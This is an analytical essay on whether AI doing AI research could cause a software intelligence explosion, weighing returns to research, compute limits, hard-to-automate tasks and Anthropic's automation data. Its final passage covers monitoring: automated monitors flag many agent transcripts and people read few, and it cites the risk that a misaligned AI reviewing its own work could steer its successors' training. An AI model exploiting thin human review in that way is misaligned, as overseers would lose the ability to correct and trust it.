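Counting authors is a crude way to measure effort. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field uses, while a broad one includes people who contribute nothing. Neither mistake biases the estimates of r if the miscounted group grows at the same rate as everyone else. But if unpublished work inside companies has grown faster than published work, for example, the estimates are too high.

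Turning a historical estimate into one for an explosion takes further guesswork. Davidson and Houlden start from vision and make five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
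| Researchers stop getting access to larger-scale hardware | 1.7 |
| Good ideas become scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The first adjustment, which doubles r, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The later steps all scale with this doubling, so removing it would cut the final r to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden separately estimated r from savings in running costs alone and got a value between 1 and 2, but this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments, all of which lower r.

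An r of 1.2 may still be a reasonable central guess, but the evidence can't show whether r is somewhat above or somewhat below 1.

### Software gains that depended on growing compute

The adjustment for larger-scale hardware addresses the most serious objection to these estimates. Almost all the data on software progress come from years when training compute was growing very fast. If new algorithms worked well only because companies kept giving them more compute, they would help less on a fixed stock of chips.

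*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It considered whether some algorithms change how quickly performance improves with scale, but treated the effect as negligible because there was almost no support for it in the historical data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with well-known improvements removed and measuring how much more compute the models needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. After adding generous estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

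Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was about eightfold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one, and they estimated about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. The second big change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, though, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond anything they trained.

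This creates a problem for estimates of r. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, but companies had kept scaling up. Software would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with the first transformers. The measured growth of software, which is the numerator of r, can therefore rise without any new ideas.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 352-fold, or 8.5 doublings, with the compute available in 2023. With 2017 compute, the advantage was 6.3 doublings, so about a quarter of the doublings came from the growth in compute after the transformer was invented. If every past gain shrank by the same proportion, an r of 1.4 would fall to 1.04. The comparison between 2017 and 2023 is loose because the two figures use slightly different versions of the transformer.

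Davidson and Houlden made a larger correction of this kind. They compared two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in image recognition, every nine months according to Epoch AI and every 16 months according to OpenAI. OpenAI's method tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it captures less of the gains that appear only at larger scale. They multiplied r by 9/16, which lowered it from 3 to 1.7. Applying the same correction to the original 1.4 would give 0.8, about the same as for chess.

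Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more optimistic reading of the same evidence, in which researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements that work at the scale they already have. Nobody knows how many such improvements exist, because no leading company has had to depend on them.

### Davidson's reply

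Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the objection lowers r but argues that the effect is probably small. Its size depends on how long companies wait between inventing an algorithm and measuring its benefit.

In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. That figure overstates the gain the company would get in an explosion, when it would have no extra compute. The company should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

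On these numbers, the correction removes 24% of the doublings, which would lower an r of 1.5 to 1.14. But Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the error smaller. Over four months, a company finds about a third as many improvements as in a year, and its compute grows about a third as much on a logarithmic scale. The exaggeration depends on both, so it is about a ninth as large, while the gain is about a third as large. The correction therefore falls to roughly 8%, which lowers an r of 1.5 to about 1.4.

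The argument is convincing for figures that companies calculate this way. It is much less convincing for the published estimates, since the 22,000-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues questioned covers 11 years. Davidson is also guessing about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the comparison at equal compute. A company that already trains smaller versions of its models could do this easily, and outsiders would learn more about r from it than from another study of published papers.

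Measuring more often also can't show what would happen if compute stayed fixed for years. Researchers might use up the improvements available at one scale and find few new ones until they got more chips. The model represents this only through the fall in r, which Davidson and Houlden set by assumption. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might also fail to recognise an algorithm that helps only in a large training run.

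### A speedup without a date

These models measure time from the day AI takes over the research, so that date has to come from another source. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress would be ten times as fast by late 2029 if AI took over in mid-2028, and by mid-2034 if it took over at the start of 2033, as in the updated version of Davidson's compute model.

The gradual version of Davidson and Houlden's simulation doesn't avoid this. In it, AI's contribution builds up over five years. They chose five years because they expect compute for AI development to keep growing rapidly for about that long.

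The date of full automation also affects the speedup slightly. In their last adjustment to r, Davidson and Houlden subtract 0.5 for software progress up to 2030. If full automation came in mid-2028 and software had improved at the pace they expected, the subtraction would be about 0.3 and r would be about 1.4. But if faster software progress had brought the date forward, companies would already have found more of the easy ideas, so the earlier date would not raise r in this way.

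## The argument that experiment compute is the limit

The ideas-based models compare how fast AI researchers would multiply with how fast new ideas get harder to find. But nobody can reliably tell which machine learning ideas will work without testing them, and testing them takes chips. If a company has enough chips for 1,000 useful experiments a week, a million AI researchers will think of far more than 1,000 things to try, and most of those ideas will have to wait.

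The AI researchers could still help by choosing better experiments, writing faster code to run them and stopping failing ones early. Those gains run out once nearly every experiment is well chosen and well run. Each further improvement also takes more experiments than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow, however many researchers the company had and however clever they were.

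### Erdil and Barnett's case

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argue that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely by default because research probably needs data from experiments as well as researchers. If it needed only researchers, they think an explosion would be about as likely as not. Of the software fields they know of, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year.

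This match is only suggestive, because AI also attracted more money and researchers over the same period. Erdil and Barnett accept that it can't show how far researchers could make up for missing experiments, so they use an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. At that value, they write, an explosion would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

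They don't show the calculation, but the CES function from the first section supports the claim. When σ is below 1, extra labour helps less and less as labour becomes more abundant. At σ = 0.7 with equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort at first, but only 0.27% once labour has grown tenfold. Progress accelerates only while r, measured here as the returns to labour and compute together, is larger than 1 divided by that number (0.5 at first, 0.27 later). So r has to be above 2 for acceleration to begin, and above 3.7 for it to continue after a tenfold improvement in software. If r were 3, the acceleration would stop after a fivefold improvement.

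The weak part of the argument is its value of 0.7 for σ. Running a factory with more workers per machine is very different from designing better experiments, and Epoch AI concedes that the evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, adds that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace. If their stock of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have to make up for that lost growth before they could speed anything up. Using a model by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated only about 1.7 times. Both figures also include the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so neither measures how much of the shortfall comes from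 experiments.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Nobody can observe σ directly, so they inferred it from how the companies' purchases changed as computing became cheaper.

Suppose a company wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost. It should buy compute and hire people until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount. With a CES function, this gives

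ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, the company uses 10^σ times as much compute per employee. At σ = 1 that is ten times as much, so the split of spending between compute and pay stays the same. At σ = 0.5 it is 3.2 times as much, and compute's share of spending falls. At σ = 2 it is 100 times as much, and compute's share rises.

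Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1, which implies that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of compute.

They worried that this misses something about how AI research works. As the best models grow, an experiment may have to grow with them to reveal anything useful. So they also tried a version in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

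E = x × K / T

T is the compute the company uses for training, and x is how many times smaller than a full-size run an experiment can be while still teaching researchers what they need. If a run a thousandth of the full size is enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

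### How one dataset gives opposite answers

In a made-up example of what happened, wages stay the same and computation becomes ten times cheaper. The company's training compute and experiment compute both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff grows tenfold.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | 10 times lower | 100 times higher |
| Amount per employee | 100 times more | 10 times less |
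| Spending relative to pay | 10 times more | 10 times more |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

*The same purchases, counted in two ways*

The company spends ten times as much on compute relative to pay in both columns, but the price of compute falls in one and rises in the other. A shift in spending towards compute suggests that it can replace other inputs if it has become cheaper, but that the company can't do without it if it has become more expensive. We can't determine from the regressions which case applied to the companies, because that depends on how big a useful experiment has to be.

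Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression drastically changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. This would normally count in favour of the second version, but their figure for experiment compute is a third of their figure for training compute. The regression therefore uses a variable equal to three times experiment compute to explain experiment compute per employee. Adding such a variable could change the estimate even if the first version were correct. The overlap also helps explain why the second version appears to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation in the data.

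### The constant ratio and other weak points

The one-third ratio comes from the press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Whitfill and Wu applied it to all four companies in every year, and they call it their coarsest variable. Their method uses only changes over time, so even a large error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. But if the true ratio changed over time, both answers could change.

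In the example, suppose experiment compute had grown only 100-fold while training compute grew 1,000-fold. Compute per employee would then have risen tenfold, giving a σ of 1. The number of near-frontier experiments would have fallen tenfold and experiments per employee 100-fold, while the price of each experiment rose 100-fold, which also gives a σ of 1. The two versions would then agree that experiment compute is neither a hard limit nor easy to replace. If the ratio of experiment compute to training compute is instead held constant, the number of experiments never changes in the data, so the second version's estimate depends only on changes in headcount, prices and the size of training runs.

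The other data have gaps too. DeepMind's accounts give reliable wages up to 2023 and OpenAI's give them for 2016 to 2018, but for the rest Whitfill and Wu relied on sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff, which doesn't matter if researchers were a constant share of employees. That seems unlikely for OpenAI, which turned from a research laboratory into a seller of consumer products during the period. The method also assumes that companies could buy as many chips and hire as many researchers as they wanted at market prices.

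Whitfill and Wu checked how much the results depended on particular choices.

| Data used | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

*Estimates of σ*

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is fair for the right-hand column but overstates the similarity in the left, where one change takes σ from far above 1 to slightly below it. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to exclude values below 1.

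When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data, the 95% interval for their main near-frontier estimate reaches about 0.7. So even the more pessimistic version is just compatible with the manufacturing figure, and it doesn't establish that extra researchers would be useless.

### When progress can explode

Whitfill and Wu work out what each value of σ implies when AI can replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. They call growth explosive if the growth rate of software quality rises without limit.

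| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, λ is the duplication penalty and γ is the weight on compute, all as in the first section.

When σ is above 1, labour can grow without meeting a ceiling, and the condition is r > 1, as in the ideas-based models. When σ is exactly 1, only the labour part of research effort grows, so r has to be higher. If labour and compute have equal weights, r has to be above 2.

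When σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that the growth rate rises without extra effort. If that were so, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and nothing in the history of technology suggests it.

Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.75, which makes r 1.25. With equal weights, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.15 if σ is above 1, 0.78 if σ is 1, and 0.4 if σ is below 1. Only the first exceeds 1, so this r, though promising on its own, leads to an explosion only if labour can readily replace experiment compute.

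A σ just below 1 still leaves a very high ceiling on research effort. At 0.89, the lowest estimate in the raw-compute column, effort could rise more than 300-fold with equal weights, even though the conditions rule out an explosion unless φ is above 1.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. He argues that compute matters only because experiments require it, and that each experiment can come to require less. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software would then increase the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers.

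This is a powerful reply if it is right. When both inputs to a CES function double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. If F₀ is research effort at the start, then

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × (A × F₀)^λ = θ × F₀^λ × A^(φ+λ)

The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.75, progress would explode even if researchers and experiments couldn't replace each other at all.

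The reply fails if experiments have to stay close to the frontier. Better algorithms help the frontier training run as much as they help the experiments, so a company that uses them to build a more capable model can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, accept this, writing that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion isn't possible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier runs, and that nobody knows whether it does.

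A company could get around the problem for a while by keeping its best model equally capable while reducing the compute it needs. Its experiments would also need less compute, so it could run more copies of the model and more experiments. But the additional AI researchers would be no more capable than the existing ones, so this would help only if more of the same researchers could find the next improvement.

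### Learning from small runs

Davidson also argues that experiments need not be near the frontier. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were a hard limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

The argument works well against a σ near zero. The number of researchers grew over the same decade, but at σ = 0 no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. The argument is weaker against a σ of 0.7, where extra researchers could have partly made up for them. The world's total supply of chips may also be the wrong measure, because most algorithmic progress at the frontier comes from a few companies, which may have acquired chips faster than everyone else. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about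 ten times as much as its final training runs, enough to pay for a fair number of experiments at a tenth of full size. Nobody outside the companies has a ten-year record of this ratio.

Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, most famously with scaling laws. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from runs a hundredth of the size, they could run 100 times as many on the same chips. Better extrapolation means a larger x in Whitfill and Wu's formula, but they hold x constant, so their estimate leaves out the most obvious way for clever researchers to save compute.

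Extrapolation is also easier in one respect when the stock of chips is fixed. The largest training run can't keep growing, so researchers no longer have to guess what will work at a scale nobody has tried. But small runs can miss the benefit of algorithms whose performance depends on scale, a problem Forethought also raises. A larger x therefore raises the ceiling on research effort, perhaps by a lot, but removes it only if x can keep rising.

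Some routes to better AI, such as improving the scaffolding around an existing model, don't require large experiments. Davidson argues that the objection succeeds only if compute limits every route, since companies will use whichever one best suits abundant labour. That is true, but that one route would have to produce a great deal of progress. Testing scaffolding also takes compute, because checking whether it helps on week-long tasks means running an agent on many of them.

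### Implausibly low ceilings

Davidson's other main argument concerns what a low σ would mean in practice. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, the ceiling on research effort is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. At σ = 0.7, a company that gained trillions of researchers, all far cleverer than any human, could do research only about five times as fast as it does today. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. This leads him to a σ between about 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from other industries, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

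| Research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.5 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times as much | 5.0 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

*Research effort relative to the start, with experiment compute fixed and equal weights*

The intuition is reasonable, since abundant labour could improve every part of the process at once, from low-level code to the choice of experiments, and a factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, human talent alone would be enough to exceed a fivefold ceiling on the speed-up. But the survey was small, and the respondents were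 guessing about the value of their own profession. The ceilings that Davidson considers plausible come from his own thinking and from conversations with researchers.

The argument also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour has only a third of the weight, as researchers' share of training costs suggests, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 falls from 5 to 2.6. If labour has three-quarters of the weight, the ceiling rises to 25, which Davidson would find only slightly too low. Critics who think the ceiling is too low may therefore be rejecting the value of σ when the problem is the weights.

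The duplication penalty lowers the ceilings further. Davidson's calculation treats research effort and the pace of progress as the same thing, but his model with Houlden uses a penalty of 0.6. That penalty turns a 32-fold ceiling on effort into an eightfold ceiling on the pace of progress, which is below the minimum he considers plausible. To keep a 30-fold ceiling on the pace of progress, σ would have to be about 0.89 or higher.

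Davidson concludes that compute wouldn't matter much in the early stages of an explosion, because values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. The results are close at ten times the labour, but at 1,000 times they already differ by a factor of three. Full automation could bring that much labour almost at once. Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation with a 900-fold increase and set σ to 1.

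He also suggests that σ may rise with time. Studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find higher values, possibly because companies need time to work out how best to use their new mix of inputs. Very fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. That speed is plausible for changes to scheduling and management, but finding a research method that needs fewer experiments might itself take experiments.

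Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. If software efficiency normally triples every year, a gain that large would normally take more than ten years. A limit of five times the normal pace would allow at most a 243-fold gain in a year, so an explosion by this definition requires a much higher limit than the manufacturing estimate gives.

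Whitfill has since become more cautious about the bottleneck. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any of the proposed limits, including experiments, was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill and Wu had already proposed randomised trials to measure σ. A company could give some teams more chips and others more AI labour, then compare how much each group's progress improved. Trials with modest changes would show which input is scarcer today, but a company could test the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour only after automating much of its research.

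## The argument that the hardest task to automate is the limit

According to this argument, the essential task that is hardest to automate limits the pace of AI research, even at a company with plenty of chips. A research project needs someone to choose a problem, design experiments, write code, keep the training run going and interpret the results. If AI did everything instantly except choosing the problem, projects would start only as fast as people could choose problems, and neither faster AI nor more of it would help.

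Faster computers have already run into a similar limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, though nobody who uses one is 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Economists call tasks that limit the whole process weak links. Their standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well the other parts worked.

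### A ceiling on research effort

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) built a growth model around this idea. In the model, production and research each consist of many tasks, which automation gradually moves from people to machines. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the result as follows: AI could in principle set off explosive growth by generating ideas, but the activities that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) reduces the effect of AI on a research field to three things: the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He measures bottleneck strength with the elasticity σ, which here describes how easily one research task can make up for another.

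Suppose, as in Davidson's takeoff model, that people move to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does a share α of research tasks in unlimited quantity and at no cost, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most research effort that L researchers can produce:

R = L × [1/(1 − α)]^(1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. If σ is 0, every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions, so research effort can rise at most tenfold. At σ = 0.61, the value from *GATE*, abundant automated work partly makes up for scarce human work. The exponent on the tenfold gain is then 2.56, which raises the ceiling to about 370-fold.

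| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

*Highest possible research effort relative to the start, if staff move freely to the remaining tasks*

The σ = 0 column is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much extra processors can speed up a program. If AI does a share α of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

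1 / [(1 − α) + α/s]

times as fast. With 90% of the work automated, AI that is ten times as fast as people makes the job 5.3 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI only 10 times.

In this case, automating the first 98% of tasks raises the ceiling from 1 to 50, and automating just one more percent raises it to 100. Under a higher σ, a company may run short of AI labour before it gets near the ceiling. If its AI labour is worth 100 times its human staff, going from 90% to 95% automation doubles research effort at σ = 0 but adds only about a third at σ = 0.61, from 68 times the starting level to 91.

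The Baumol effect describes the same limit in terms of cost. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet still takes four players, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods, which keep getting cheaper to make. In AI research, once code costs almost nothing, nearly all of a project's cost and time comes from the steps people still do. Further improvements in coding then make little difference to the total.

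### Whether freed staff can do the remaining work

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a model of this kind to the American economy with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. Most growth came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950 while the existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact figure deserves little trust because Jones and Tonetti got their history of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT. The figure also falls to 57% with σ at 0.1.

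They also calculate that making machines infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work would raise output by less than a fifth. This seems far more pessimistic than the table, partly because the calculation assumes that workers whose jobs disappear don't move to the remaining tasks. Under that assumption, the exponent in the ceiling is σ/(1 − σ) instead of 1/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.3 and 90% of research tasks automated, this lowers the ceiling from 27 to 2.7.

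For an AI company, the ceiling depends on whether people who used to write code can do the remaining work. If that work is reading logs and checking results, most of them probably can. If it is choosing which research direction to pursue, and only a dozen people at the company are good at that, freeing a thousand programmers adds little. The ceiling probably lies between the values the two formulas give, and could be close to the lower one.

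In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth also depends heavily on the speed of automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The simulations suggest that the two sides may also be assuming very different rates of automation.

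### What people still do at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to measure automation directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the underlying catalogue sorts Anthropic's work on models into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it.

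*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large chunks under close direction while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. It also reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February 2026.

These two shares give very different ceilings. The ceiling is 10 at σ = 0 and 370 at σ = 0.61 if everything at "collaborates" or above counts as automated, but 1.4 and 2.2 if only the work that Claude leads counts. The stricter count is closer to the model's definition of automation, because a person who directs every step is still doing part of the task.

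The most important information in the catalogue for the weak-link argument is which of the 378 categories lag behind, but Anthropic published only the totals. If the weights reflect current staff time, they also bias the totals, because a task that AI has taken over completely takes no staff time and so drops out.

### Candidates for the weakest link

Choosing problems is the most popular candidate for the hardest task to automate. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed over direction-setting and major go/no-go decisions to AI less than any other part of research. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. In METR's November test, models proposed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of the proposals useful, which suggests that models really are weak at choosing problems. But companies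 may be keeping some of these decisions with people by choice, and a company in a hurry could decide to hand them over.

The evidence on judging results is more favourable to AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, and had a separate AI agent write the code so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experiment compute than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. This is strong evidence that AI can learn from experiments when success is clearly defined. It is much weaker evidence about ambiguous results, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked answers.

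There is very little evidence on how well AI can debug large training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* classifies overseeing training as engineering, the side of the work where AI has advanced furthest. But the volume of code that AI writes doesn't show whether it can find out why a run on thousands of chips has started to go wrong. Each *TasteVal* attempt used a single chip for up to 40 hours, so a mistake wasted little compute and the model could try again.

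Waiting for training to finish is a different kind of limit, because greater intelligence can't make a given run finish instantly. Suppose a company takes a year to produce each generation of models, including three months for the final training run. If everything else took no time, it could produce new generations only four times as fast. It could shorten the runs by accepting less capable models, and Davidson and Houlden found that forcing companies to shorten them hardly changed their simulated explosion. Similarly, a bigger cluster lets a company run more small experiments at once, but doesn't give it more rounds of learning from the results.

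The clearest bottleneck at present is human attention. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, removing those waits would make the average session five times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up by less, since people often run several sessions at once and an idle agent delays their work little. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced.

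### The apple-picking model

The ceiling formula treats a task as either automated or not. In practice, an agent may do part of a task very well and the rest not at all. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improving an algorithm to picking apples with a robot that works quickly and may find apples that people missed, but can reach only the lower branches.

If q is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, the share that nobody has found yet is

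U = q × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which a unit of each finds improvements within its reach. Human effort reduces both terms, while agents reduce only the first. A share 1 − q always remains, however much the company spends on agents alone.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them five times as fast as people for the same money. The company should start with agents and switch to people once the agents have found five-sixths of the improvements they can reach, because an extra dollar then buys as much progress from either. Half of all the improvements remain at that point, and agents can't reach 80% of those. People then find the remaining improvements at the same proportional rate as they would have without agents.

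Agents therefore produce a jump in progress, after which the rate returns to its old level until a more capable agent can reach higher. In most of the other models, a given increase in AI labour keeps adding to research effort for as long as it lasts. The apple-picking model also implies that running an agent twice doesn't achieve twice as much. On an admittedly loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty put the agents' reach in March 2026 at a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

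Some of that evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the record has fallen from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. People invented Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. Two changes credited to AI systems saved about 1% each, one of them by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. In a separate test, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. Around 20 worked, for a total gain of 11%, and most of those were adjustments to existing settings.

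Agents have also beaten the best human solutions. One AI system made a chip-level program more than 15% faster than any human version. The engineers who set the task, however, thought it used a strategy like that of the best people and executed it better. All these examples date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of the best results today's agents can achieve. *TasteVal* has newer evidence of a similar pattern. Since December 2025, the best models' compute efficiency in finding good answers has doubled every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have kept doubling only about every 15 months.

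The apple-picking model allows for self-sustaining acceleration. When the tree is AI research, each improvement makes the next generation of agents a little taller. Progress sustains itself if there are enough improvements just above the agents' current reach. This means each doubling of the agents' time horizon must make them good enough at research to produce more than one further doubling in the next generation. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well on prompts and scaffolding, where tests are cheap, and worse on pretraining, where it can take a lot of time and money to learn whether a change works at scale.

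Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the compute for experiments and the help that AI gives human researchers. It also assumes that human discoveries don't bring new improvements within the agents' reach, though they think this does happen in reality. If so, a company that alternated between human and agent research would get more from its agents than the single jump in the model.

### Working around the last task

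One reply to the weak-link argument is that companies change which tasks they do once some become nearly free. Wilmers and colleagues describe Anthropic's staff moving to "meta-work", which means building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring whole pipelines instead of reading every output. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. Jones and Tonetti's own model allows for some of this, since capital can replace labour more easily than σ implies when businesses can automate more tasks.

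A company can also ease a bottleneck by doing less of the task. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. People don't have to review everything, which would slow research drastically. Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to hand over review and decisions to AI too, even though a misaligned AI could then influence the training of its successors. Human review may therefore do little to limit the speed of research, even where it is important for safety.

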